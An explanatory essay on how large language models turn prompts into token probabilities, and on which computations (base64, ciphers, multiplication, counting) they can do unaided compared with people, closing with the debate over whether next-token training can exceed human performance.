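# What language models can compute that unaided people cannot, and what this shows about how they work

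## What happens between a prompt and a model's answer?

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People mostly use them for work that a competent person could also do, such as drafting a letter or explaining a tax rule. But the models can also do some things that hardly anyone can do in their head, such as decoding a long encoded string on sight, keeping an exact count of the characters in a line, and predicting the next word of an ordinary text more accurately than human readers.

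Some researchers take these abilities as evidence that the models calculate, while others attribute them to a very large memory for text, aided by rules of thumb. The two groups disagree about what a model does between receiving a prompt (the text that a user submits) and returning an answer. The sentence "The cat sat on the mat" is enough to explain this process.

### From text to probabilities

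Software first cuts the text into tokens, which *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) defines as words or parts of words. A punctuation mark can also be a token. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to course slides from UT Austin. If each word of the example is one token, the model receives six numbers instead of letters. The number for "mat" doesn't show how the word is spelled, so a model that spells or counts letters correctly must have learned the spelling of its tokens in training.

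Now give the model only the first five tokens, "The cat sat on the". Its output is a list of probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary, which add up to one. Several continuations are reasonable: *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) uses the same phrase and offers "mat", "floor" and "couch". A model might put 0.4 on "mat", 0.2 on "floor" and 0.1 on "couch", and spread the rest thinly over some fifty thousand others. (These figures, like those below for the same sentence, are invented for illustration.)

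A forward pass is one run of the input through the whole network, ending in such a list. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer begins the pass by replacing each token with a vector, a long row of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3) that includes information about the token's place in the sequence. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) picture this in *Speech and Language Processing* as a column of layers over each token.

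Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feedforward sublayer. Attention moves information between positions. It uses several heads that work in parallel, each of which can carry information from one token's column into another's (Rose-Hulman slides, 2025). The feedforward sublayer then processes the information at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. In the example, the vector above the second "the" starts out representing only an article. Attention can add information from earlier tokens, such as that there is a cat and that it sat on something, and the feedforward sublayers can turn this into something like "a surface that suits a cat". This description is simplified, and finding out what the vectors actually represent takes experiments. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the last position into a score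 for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the network, which limits what a single pass can compute. The model uses the same number of layers to predict "mat" after "The cat sat on the" as it does to predict the last digit of a long multiplication.

Each pass through the model gives probabilities for only the next token. The surrounding software picks a token, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by taking the most likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes. If the software picks "mat", the next input is "The cat sat on the mat", and the likely next token is a full stop. If it picks "floor", the text continues from there, and the 0.4 probability that "mat" had received has no further effect. Later passes can reuse vectors that earlier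 passes computed, but the model could recompute all of them from the text alone, so only the tokens carry a choice from one pass to the next.

### Training on text, and training on answers

Training sets the model's parameters. Boris the Brave's *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) illustrates this with a sentence cut into pairs of a context and the token that follows it: "The" with "cat", "The cat" with "sat", and so on. For each pair, the model outputs probabilities for the next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next. This process repeats tens of trillions of times.

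The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of *K* tokens it is

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token actually found at position *k*, given all the tokens before it. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sums the same quantity over every text in the training set. With natural logarithms, a model that gave "mat" 0.4 incurs a loss of about 0.92 at that position. Had it given "mat" 0.01, the loss would be 4.6, and complete certainty would have cost nothing. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so minimising this sum amounts to making the training texts as probable as possible.

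If texts continue "The cat sat on the" with "mat" in 40 per cent of cases and with "floor" in 20 per cent, a model gets the lowest average loss by giving the words exactly those probabilities. The objective thus favours what people write, whether or not it is true. *PretrainRL* (2026) names the uneven frequency of facts in training text as a primary source of models' false statements. The loss also doesn't depend on how the network arrives at a probability. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The square root of 4 is", which should continue with "2". A network could predict "2" by storing the sentence or by working out the root, and the loss would be the same.

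During training, a model always receives the true preceding text, even where its own prediction would have been wrong, but in use it has to continue from its own earlier output. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) treats these as two distinct kinds of next-token prediction.

This stage produces a base model, which continues text but does not necessarily answer questions. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, a small and very old model. GPT-2 treated the words as the start of a sentence in a history book and invented a president who resigned under fire. This example makes base models look less capable than they are. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt such as "Q: Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:" makes the answer itself the likely continuation.

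Developers then put the base model through post-training. In instruction tuning, they continue training it on instructions paired with suitable responses. Reinforcement learning changes the objective. The model writes a whole answer, a person or a program scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Take the instruction "Finish this with a word that rhymes with 'hat': The cat sat on the". "Mat" gets the full score and "floor" gets zero, regardless of how often each word follows that phrase in the training texts. After enough of this training, a probability of 0.97 for "mat" is no longer an estimate of how often texts continue that way. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the International AI Safety Report, efforts to improve models' capabilities increasingly focus on post-training.

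### Three senses of "next-token prediction"

The phrase "next-token predictor" can describe a model's output format, its training objective or its internal method. It accurately describes the output format of both base models and chatbots, since every forward pass ends in probabilities over the next token. It also describes the whole training objective of a base model, but not that of a model that has gone through reinforcement learning. Piper writes that today's chatbots are not simply next-token predictors; a reader replied under the article that language models are exactly that at every stage of production. Piper is talking about training and the reader mostly about output, so they do not really contradict each other on this point.

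"Next-token prediction" can also describe the network's internal method, meaning that it reaches its probabilities by something like looking up which words tend to follow which. Neither of the other senses implies this. Suppose the example sentence appears on a page that allows 20 characters to a line. "The cat sat on the" takes up 18, and a space plus "mat" would bring the line to 22, so the correct next token is a line break. Predicting that break is next-token prediction in the output-format sense, but the network has to keep track of the line's length to do it, and knowing how often "mat" follows "the" doesn't help.

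Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude does this task and found, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, that the network represents the character count internally and compares it with other quantities by geometric operations. The essay also draws an analogy with evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction, although a person doing sums is not thinking about either. The analogy is enough to show that we can't infer a model's internal method from its training objective. It doesn't show which method a particular model uses on a particular task, and on many tasks a network might well do something close to looking words up.

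### What counts as unaided

A person works unaided when she has no paper, calculator or reference material. For a model, "unaided" means without tools and without a chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes as tokens before its answer.

"The cat sat on the mat" has 17 letters. If a model asked to count them has to reply with the number alone, and "17" is one token, all the counting has to happen in one forward pass. With a chain of thought, the model can write down 3, 3, 3, 2, 3 and 3 and then add them up. The written tokens hold intermediate results for later passes to use, as paper does for a person, and each token brings another run through all the layers. With a code tool, the model writes a one-line program and an ordinary interpreter does the counting, which shows that the model can write the program. A person who used paper or a program in this way would not get credit for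 mental arithmetic.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, similarly describes answering directly as "no scratch work, no checking, no changing approach halfway through". Even a direct answer takes many forward passes if it is long. A model decoding a paragraph runs a new pass for each token it writes, with the exact text of the prompt and its output so far available each time. A person reciting the same paragraph aloud has to remember how far she has got. The definition rules out outside help for both, but their situations are still unequal, which may explain some of the model's advantage on long strings.

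Experimenters can easily exclude tools by not offering any in the request, but hidden reasoning is more of a problem. Many current models write a chain of thought that users cannot read. Anthropic returns at most a summary of it, and according to OpenAI's developer guide, the hidden part can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. A number that appears in a chat window without visible working is therefore not evidence of mental calculation.

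Some models have a setting that turns the reasoning off. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, lists GPT-5.1 among them. The two companies' guides cover newer models.

| Model | Can a request turn off reasoning before the answer? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes; off by default | Microsoft |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes, except at the two highest effort levels | Anthropic |
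| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | No | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No | OpenAI |

Outside researchers therefore cannot reliably test several of the newest models without reasoning. Evidence has to come from somewhat older or smaller models, or from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run while watching every token. Anthropic says that a model may skip its reasoning on a simple request, in which case the response contains no reasoning block. An experimenter could collect only those answers, but the sample would be heavily skewed towards easy questions.

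Even when a model's reasoning can be switched off, careful experimenters check the records. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens with each response. *Base64Bench*, a test of how well models handle base64 (a code that rewrites data as a string of ordinary characters), could not fully turn off one model's reasoning, so it used the "minimal" setting and found no reasoning tokens in the logs. This is decent evidence that the model didn't reason, although it depends on the company's own count. A tight limit on output length also helps, because OpenAI counts hidden tokens towards the limit and a model that reasons at length will run out of room before it answers. Experimenters can also write the opening of the reply themselves, for instance "The number of letters is", so that the number has to come next. Claude Fable 5.1 rejects such requests, according to *Claude Fable 5.1* in the documentation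 for LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to many companies' models.

### Three interpretations

Suppose that a model answers "17" under these conditions. One interpretation is that the network computes the answer with a general counting procedure, which would give the right answer for any sentence up to some length. "Next-token prediction" is then a poor description of its internal method. Another interpretation is that the ability is emergent. This can mean that it appears abruptly as models grow, or that the network has acquired a new higher-level organisation, so that "it counts letters" explains its behaviour better than a description of its parameters would. A third interpretation, held by sceptics, is that recall and heuristics are enough. The sentence is a stock example, and its letter count may well appear in the training text. A heuristic, a rule that works only for some inputs,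 also gets close without counting letters: six short words at three letters each make 18, which is one too many because "on" has two. *Base64Bench* raises the same doubt about its own results, since a model may have memorised the encoded form of a common opening phrase but can hardly have memorised the encoded form of a random key. A single correct "17" is compatible with all three interpretations, and each can be true of different tasks or of different parts of one task.

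## Which computations on long strings can models do that unaided people cannot?

Base64 is a good test for an ability that people lack, because an answer is right only if every character is correct, and a short program can check it. The code represents pictures and other files as plain text so that they can pass through older systems that could carry nothing else. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) sets out the standard form.

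### How "Cat" becomes "Q2F0"

A computer stores each character of English text as a number written in eight bits, each 0 or 1. Base64 takes three characters, or 24 bits, at a time.

| Character | Number | Eight bits |
|---|---|---|
| C | 67 | 01000011 |
| a | 97 | 01100001 |
| t | 116 | 01110100 |

It then splits the 24 bits into four groups of six. Six bits can express any number from 0 to 63, and each number has a symbol. Capital letters stand for 0 to 25, lowercase letters for 26 to 51, digits for 52 to 61, "+" for 62 and "/" for 63.

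| Six bits | Number | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 010000 | 16 | Q |
| 110110 | 54 | 2 |
| 000101 | 5 | F |
| 110100 | 52 | 0 |

The cuts between symbols do not fall where the letters end. The "2" takes two of its bits from "C" and four from "a", so no letter has a fixed translation. "Cut" becomes "Q3V0", which differs from "Q2F0" in two places although only one letter has changed. A space in front of "Cat" pushes every bit along and gives "IENhdA==", which has no symbol in common with "Q2F0". (The equals signs fill up an incomplete last group.)

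Someone who knew both tables by heart could probably encode "Cat" in her head. She would look up three letters, regroup the bits, convert four pieces into numbers and look up four symbols, which is about a dozen steps. A string of 130 characters has 44 such groups, so she would need about five hundred steps, keeping track of her place throughout.

Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, is too small for this. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its limit at about seven items, which is also roughly how many digits an adult can repeat after hearing them once. In 2001 Nelson Cowan argued for a limit closer to four when people cannot rehearse the items or combine them into larger units. Twenty-four bits are too many on either estimate, unless she remembers them in larger pieces, such as "67" instead of "01000011". After a few groups she is likely to drop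 a bit or lose her place.

Practice can raise these limits a lot, but mostly for the kind of material practiced. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon reported in 1980 that a student with an ordinary memory increased the number of digits he could recall from 7 to 79 over about 230 hours of practice, largely by treating groups of digits as running times. When the experimenters gave him letters instead, he could recall only about six.

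Much also depends on whether she can see the string. Each group of three characters is translated independently, so if the string stays on a screen and she dictates each symbol as she finds it, a slip spoils only that group. A patient person who knew the tables could then get through 130 characters, very slowly. If she only hears the string, she has to memorise it first, and hardly anyone could do that without special training.

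### What models score on base64

In an early demonstration, *LLMs Understand Base64* (2024), Florian Hartmann encoded questions such as "What is 2 + 3?" and "What is the capital of Finland?" in base64 and gave models only the encoded text. ChatGPT and Gemini usually answered correctly, although models sometimes replied in base64, merely decoded the question or refused to respond. Hartmann guessed that web pages contain a great deal of base64, and that learning the rule is easier for a model than storing every instance. The demonstration can't confirm this because the questions are short and familiar. A model that decoded only "cap_tal of Finl_nd" would still answer "Helsinki".

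*Base64Bench*, published in October 2025, tests whether models can encode and decode Base64 exactly. Its data set has 1,700 texts, fifty of each of 34 kinds, including "Hello World", error messages, web addresses, made-up access keys and very long random strings. Each model had to encode every text and decode every encoded text, for a total of 3,400 tasks. The models had no tools and were told to reply with only the resulting string.

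Exact-match accuracy was 75.9 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 73.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 65.8 per cent for GPT-5 at its "minimal" reasoning setting. Many of the wrong answers were nearly right. The benchmark also scores how similar each answer is to the correct one, based on the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. When answers at least 95 per cent similar counted as successes, the success rates of the two Claude models rose to 91.6 and 89.7 per cent.

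These averages depend heavily on the mix of texts, since almost any model can encode a common word and none could encode the longest strings. The random strings of about 130 characters are more informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded 42 per cent of them without error and decoded 58 per cent without error. If its errors fell independently on each character, it got about 99.3 per cent of characters right when encoding and about 99.6 per cent when decoding. At those rates, it would encode a string of 800 characters perfectly about once in 200 attempts and decode one perfectly three or four times in 100.

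Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded one string of about 800 characters correctly, but no model correctly encoded any of the keys of about 1,700 characters or the strings of about 3,200. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the only model to decode any string of about 800 random characters or more, including one of the long keys. A small, steady error rate would produce roughly this pattern, although real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. The failures on long strings therefore need not mean that the model's method stops working at some length.

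Most models decoded better than they encoded. Familiar words could explain some of this, because a model that recovers "capi" can guess "capital". They don't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet also decoded random strings better than it encoded them, since those contain no words to guess. Familiarity mattered much more for the small models, which could handle common words and technical phrases but mostly failed on random text. This suggests that they had stored many encodings and had little ability to work out others.

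The benchmark's random strings rule out recall of whole strings, but they don't show whether the larger models work on the bits or translate each group of three characters from a memorized table. The groups are independent, and ordinary keyboard characters form only about 860,000 different groups, so a large model could in principle have learned most of the table. It would still need to find where each group begins, which is awkward because tokens don't line up with the groups. Translating from a table would also count as a general procedure, since it would work for any string up to some length. Schoolchildren do long multiplication in a similar way, using times tables they have memorized.

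The scores also leave out some strong models of the time, because Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the tasks or set off their developer's safety filters too often to give usable results. In a more recent control test, in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), Claude, GPT and Gemini models each recovered at least 86 of 87 base64 messages. That result alone does not show how well they would do without a chain of thought.

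### Ciphers and compression codes

Academic benchmarks have extended such tests to other codes. *StringLLM* (2024) includes tasks such as reversing a string, counting a given character in it and reporting its length. It applies them to random strings and to hashes, which are meaningless strings that programs compute from other data.

Several benchmarks use the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so that a shift of three turns "cat" into "fdw". *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) uses it because anyone can make a new problem by changing the text and the shift, so the answer cannot have been in a model's training data. The paper tested GPT-4o and five open-weight models without external tools, and recorded both the share of wrong characters and how often the whole answer was correct. The cipher is easier for a person than base64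 because each letter can be decoded separately. Most people could decode a word or two in their heads, and a page would mainly take more time.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites an earlier study by Noever, which found that models such as GPT-4 solved 77 per cent of simple ciphers in 2023. That is much better than an untrained person would do in her head, but worse than someone would do with a pencil. Models are also better at solving a cipher when the decoded answer is a likely piece of text.

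Compression codes are harder because their parts depend on each other. Run-length coding, which writes "aaaa" as "4a", is still simple. Huffman coding gives frequent characters shorter codes, so it must count the characters in the whole text before encoding any of them. The LZW method builds a dictionary of repeated phrases as it goes, and every later symbol depends on that dictionary. Arithmetic coding turns a text into a single number by narrowing an interval with each character, so an early error makes everything after it wrong.

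*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) tested models on all four. Most were better at compressing a string than at tasks that required reversing the process, whereas most models in Base64Bench were better at decoding. All the models scored low on arithmetic coding. QwQ, a model trained to reason at length, averaged 15.71 on it, against 8.45 for Qwen2.5-Coder, which has the same number of parameters and divides text into the same tokens. The paper concludes that the difficulty lies more in reasoning than in how the models read text. QwQ writes out its working, so its higher score does not count as an unaided result, and it still scored poorly with that help.

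Models' good scores on base64 do not carry over to codes in general. A model can process a long base64 string piece by piece, over many forward passes.

### Mental arithmetic

Models can reliably do simple addition and subtraction. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports accuracies between 98.5 and 100 per cent for four open-weight models. These were base models, so they had learned to do this only by predicting text.

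Multiplication is harder than addition. A person multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method has to work out *n*² single-digit products (4 for two-digit numbers, 16 for four-digit numbers and 64 for eight-digit numbers) and then add them up with their carries. A model that answers directly also has to write the first digit of the answer first, even though that digit can depend on carries that start at the far right. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that, across a range of models, those that did little or no reasoning were excellent at addition but very poor at multiplication, division and powers. Reasoning models did better on these tasks but used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

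*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that accuracy falls quickly as the numbers get longer and need more carrying, and that a small change in the numbers can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) measured the decline by giving small open-weight models 16,991 bare multiplication problems each, with output limited to ten tokens. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40 per cent right when both numbers had two digits, 18 per cent when one of them had three, 2.6 per cent when both had three, and 0.8 per cent when one had three and the other four. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B did much better, but still got only 26.5 per cent of the three-digit problems right. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1 per cent on average, so it generally got the size of the answer right and some of the digits wrong.

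Larger models now do much better than this. In 2023, GPT-4 struggled to multiply four-digit numbers without a calculator, according to a report cited in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025). In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 newer models 1,000 four-digit multiplication problems. They switched reasoning off, showed each model ten example problems with only the answers, and asked for an immediate answer. GPT-5.5 got 98.5 per cent right, the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B 99.3 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash 96.0 per cent. There are about 40 million different pairs of four-digit numbers, so these models are unlikely to have simply stored the answers.

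Other models from the same period did far worse. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.8 per cent, its successor Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.7, and GPT-5.2 scored 33.2. Baherwani and colleagues warn against reading the scores as a ranking. They reached the models through an outside service whose settings they could not control. For GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, they also could not write the opening of the reply, which may have skewed the selection of answers. Still, a spread from about a third to nearly all cannot be mostly noise. Models that all write fluently differ greatly in how well they multiply unaided, and newer models are not always better at it.

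Most adults could not multiply 4,729 by 8,316 without paper, but the best mental calculators could. Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 8-digit numbers (set of 10)* credits Aaryan Shukla with ten such multiplications in 2 minutes 35.41 seconds in December 2024, or about 15.5 seconds each. Multiplying two 8-digit numbers involves four times as many digit products as multiplying two 4-digit numbers.

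His other records are just as hard to reconcile with the usual estimates of working memory. Guinness World Records' *‘Human Calculator Kid’ shatters six world records with incredibly speedy mental maths* lists five more from the same day, including adding 100 four-digit numbers in 30.9 seconds and dividing ten 20-digit numbers by ten-digit ones in 5 minutes 42 seconds. In April 2026 he took the square roots of ten eight-digit numbers in 71.22 seconds, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to mentally calculate the square root of ten 8-digit numbers*.

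So most people can't multiply four-digit numbers unaided, but a few can do it easily. The strongest models are better at it than ordinary adults, but these results don't suggest that they are better than Shukla. However, Shukla takes several seconds over each problem and can carry out one step after another in that time, while a model that answers directly has only a few forward passes.

### Searching and counting

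Models can find one detail in a very long text much faster than people can. Some can take in hundreds of thousands of words at once, and attention can reach any of them. Developers test this by hiding an odd sentence in a long document and asking about it. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 hours to read 500,000 words, and she would have forgotten most of the wording by the end. She could still find the sentence if she kept the text in front of her, but it would take her longer. When the exact words are known, a word processor's search function is faster and more reliable than either a person or a model.

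Counting is the most instructive failure of language models because people do it better. *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zorzi and Testolin, 2025) reports the fullest test of counting, using two tasks that psychologists give to children. In the naming task, the model was given a string such as "table table table" and had to report how many items it contained. In the production task, it had to write a letter or word a given number of times. The targets ran from 10 to 100 in steps of ten. All the words had five letters and were single tokens, so errors could not come from a word being split into several tokens.

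Each model did the task under four sets of instructions. One told it to count explicitly and write numbers or marks as it went, and another did not mention counting. A third allowed it to count "in your mind" but forbade visible marks, and the fourth told it not to count. The table gives the average error as a share of the target, so 0.05 means missing a target of 100 by five.

| Model | Count with marks | No instruction | Count mentally | Do not count |
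|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.21 | 0.69 | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.38 | 1.71 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

With visible marks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes in valid trials of the production task, while Llama made one and GPT-4.1 made three. The naming task remained hard even with the marks. In one trial, GPT-4.1 copied out a long row of the word "storm", marked off six groups of ten, then wrote that there were seven lines of ten and answered 70.

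The models almost never counted when the instructions didn't mention counting. Hou and colleagues found only one trial in the production task in which a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so systematically. Without explicit counting, every model gave fewer exact answers, though the GPT and Gemini models stayed fairly close to the target, rather like a person estimating the size of a crowd. The models also did better with words than with letters, probably because the tokenizer can combine several repeated letters into one token.

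Only some of these results are strictly unaided. Written marks are a form of chain of thought, so the first column of the table shows what models can do with help. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and QwQ can also reason before they reply, even when asked not to count. GPT-4.1 and Llama have no such hidden stage, so their results are better evidence of unaided ability. GPT-4.1's average error when counting mentally was 0.04, which would be two items out of fifty.

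The Padova study did not test people. An adult can count fifty words on a screen by going along the row, and the explicit condition is the closest match to that. A fairer comparison for the mental and forbidden conditions would be a person who has to repeat a syllable aloud while the words go by. Psychologists use this method to stop people from counting, and people then have to estimate too.

The poor counting is consistent with Anthropic's finding that Claude tracks the length of a line internally when it predicts a line break. A network can track a quantity well enough to break lines in the right place and still be unable to report an exact total. The structure of the task also matters. In base64, each part of the answer depends on a few nearby characters, while a count depends on every item in the sequence and must be given as one number.

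### What would count as beating people?

Almost all of these tasks are possible for at least some unaided people if they can look at the string and take as long as they like. Base64, Caesar ciphers and searching are then mostly slow, although base64 also requires learning two tables. Four-digit multiplication is beyond most people. No one seems able to do such work at a model's pace, for instance writing out a 130-character string in base64 within a few seconds. This is an inference from what psychologists know about memory and from the number of steps involved. Base64Bench reports no human score, and neither Baherwani and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues tested people on their problems. Researchers have compared people and models directly at predicting text, but no trial has given both the same items under the same conditions for the abilities in this section.

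In such a trial, the person should probably be able to see the string throughout, because a model has access to its whole prompt while it answers. She would need practice, because models are trained on a great deal of base64 and arithmetic, and the student who learned to recall 79 digits suggests how much practice can help. The result would also depend on who takes part, since a randomly chosen adult, a programmer and Aaryan Shukla would give very different baselines.

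Even if a model clearly outperformed people at these computations, that alone would not show that it was intelligent. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than Shukla. Databases held more facts than any person half a century ago, and few people called them clever. The base64 and multiplication results are interesting because the model acquired these abilities in training, whereas engineers wrote the calculator's procedure into it. The results show something about what such training can produce, but not that the model understands numbers better than a person who multiplies more slowly.

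Given the string "Rm91ciBzY29yZSBhbmQgc", a base model would probably continue the Gettysburg Address in base64 more accurately than any person could. The string encodes "Four score and", a space, and the first six bits of the following "s". Base64 has been proposed as a counterexample to the view, held by some people, that a model trained on human text can only reach human level. A counterexample needs to be a clearly shown superhuman ability other than next-token prediction itself, and ideally a broad one that people value for some unrelated reason.

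This is a prediction, not a measurement, and the example has weaknesses. Lincoln's speech is among the most quoted texts in English, so the model would have memorized the words and perhaps parts of their encoding. Continuing a text is also next-token prediction in the output-format sense, which the question sets aside. The random strings in Base64Bench are better evidence, because the model is carrying out a stated task on material it cannot have seen. But they test a narrow skill, and few people would value it for its own sake, since a few lines of code can convert any string without error.

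## Can a model trained to predict human writing exceed the writers?

According to one argument, human text can only train a model up to human level. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to what people wrote. People wrote it with human abilities, so a model with the same abilities could write such text too, and nothing in the training would push it further. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a March 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that next-token prediction may be able to match human performance but not surpass it.

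Predicting what someone wrote can require abilities that the writer didn't need to write it, because the training objective scores the probability the model gave to the token the writer actually used. The argument that a model can't exceed the writers would be sound if training only required text that could pass for human.

### A list of primes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher best known for his warnings about advanced AI, made this reply to the ceiling argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors.

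Suppose that a line of the list reads "8633, 89, 97". The author picked 89 and 97, multiplied them, and wrote the product first, which takes a minute with a pencil. The predictor sees 8633 and has to put probability on 89 before it appears, so it has to undo the multiplication. There are 21 primes with two digits. A predictor that knows the format of the list, but gets no information from the product, can do no better than give each of them a probability of 1/21. Its loss on "89" is then

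$$\log_2 21 \approx 4.4 \text{ bits}$$

One bit is the loss from giving the correct answer a probability of one half. (In the natural logarithms used earlier, the same loss would be 3.04.) A predictor that can factor 8633 has no loss. After "89", finding the other prime only requires division, but a predictor that can't divide would incur a further loss. If the list gave the primes first, the predictor would only have to multiply, as the author did. Neither it nor anyone else could predict which primes she would pick.

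The figure of 4.4 bits is a maximum, because rough arithmetic can replace some of the factoring. No two-digit prime is larger than 97, and 8633 divided by 97 is 89, so both factors must lie between 89 and 97. The only primes in that range are 89 and 97, so the loss is at most one bit. For 2021, which is 43 × 47, the same reasoning leaves six candidates for the smaller factor, or about 2.6 bits.

Yudkowsky also imagines a list of hashes, each followed by the text from which a program computed it. Computing a hash is fast, but for a good hash function, the only known way to recover the text is to try one candidate after another, which a model cannot do in a single forward pass. Yudkowsky does not expect models to factor large numbers either. His examples show only that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. One reader of the post reported that skilled engineers at Google had argued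 in conversation that models could not exceed human ability, but conceded when they heard the hash example.

Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper depends on how an experiment turned out, which the researchers only had to write down. A novelist may spend an hour on a sentence, whereas the model gets one forward pass for each token. Yudkowsky credits Sutskever with saying that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes of which the text is a shadow. Sutskever said much the same in the interview with Patel. He also argued that a good enough model, if asked what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, could probably extrapolate to such a person even if nobody like that exists. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people.

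This second argument is weaker than the one about primes. Training on the list of primes corrects a model that gets them wrong, because the list contains the right answers. But no text contains the replies of a genius who never lived, so training doesn't test whether the model extrapolates to them well.

Another problem with the ceiling argument is that the training text includes the output of tools as well as what people can do in their heads. Nearly all the base64 on the web is produced by programs, and much of the arithmetic probably comes from calculators and spreadsheets. A model trained on this text imitates people together with their tools. If it does something that an unaided person can't, it has not necessarily exceeded its sources.

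### What the objective leaves open

Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI alignment, commented under Yudkowsky's post that the conclusion was right but parts of the reasoning were wrong. His main objection was that we can infer very little from a loss function about what a system with limited resources will learn. For example, some people try to predict winning lottery numbers and would profit enormously if they could, but we can't infer anything about their abilities from that.

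Yudkowsky wrote that models learn to predict human errors rather than make them, much as an actress can play a clumsy character without being clumsy. Kulveit divided errors into two kinds. If someone makes the same mistake regularly, the easiest way to predict it may be to reproduce the process that led her to it, in which case the predictor shares her weakness, at least while it imitates her. Her random slips are about as predictable as the lottery, so a system with limited resources would waste some of them by trying to predict those slips.

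Kulveit also objected to Yudkowsky's claim that the models' training task is "harder than being an actual human". He argued that the human brain is also a predictor, since part of its work is to predict sensory input. Without any limit on resources, he said, that task is as hard as predicting the internet, and doing either perfectly would require understanding more or less everything in the observable universe. Brains can make predictions about things very remote from everyday experience, as a friend of his did when working on the data analysis that led to the discovery of the Higgs boson. Kulveit argued that a fair comparison would have to fix a level of performance for each task. GPT-4 could not do what people do as well as they can, and people could not predict text as well as GPT-4, which doesn't show that either is more capable overall.

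Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, illustrated the problem with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in a sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games is only guessing, so we learn nothing about it from the difficulty of perfect play.

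Yudkowsky replied that he had meant that being human is not enough to solve the prediction task. He said he had not meant to rank the two tasks in the abstract, and agreed that such a ranking would be false. In later comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he confirmed this reading. Kulveit maintained there that the sentence more naturally compares the tasks themselves and that the step is invalid, but he did not dispute the broader argument. Both therefore accept that the objective does not limit a model to human performance. A model that already predicts as well as a person can still lower its loss by predicting better.

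Kulveit seems to be right in the narrower dispute. Yudkowsky used the disputed sentence to argue that, because the task is so hard, it would be surprising if models thought as people do. But a hard task doesn't imply an unfamiliar method, particularly when the model is far from solving it perfectly. A reviewer made the related criticism that the post's title calls the models predictors, which is a claim about their internal method, when the post shows only that they are trained to predict.

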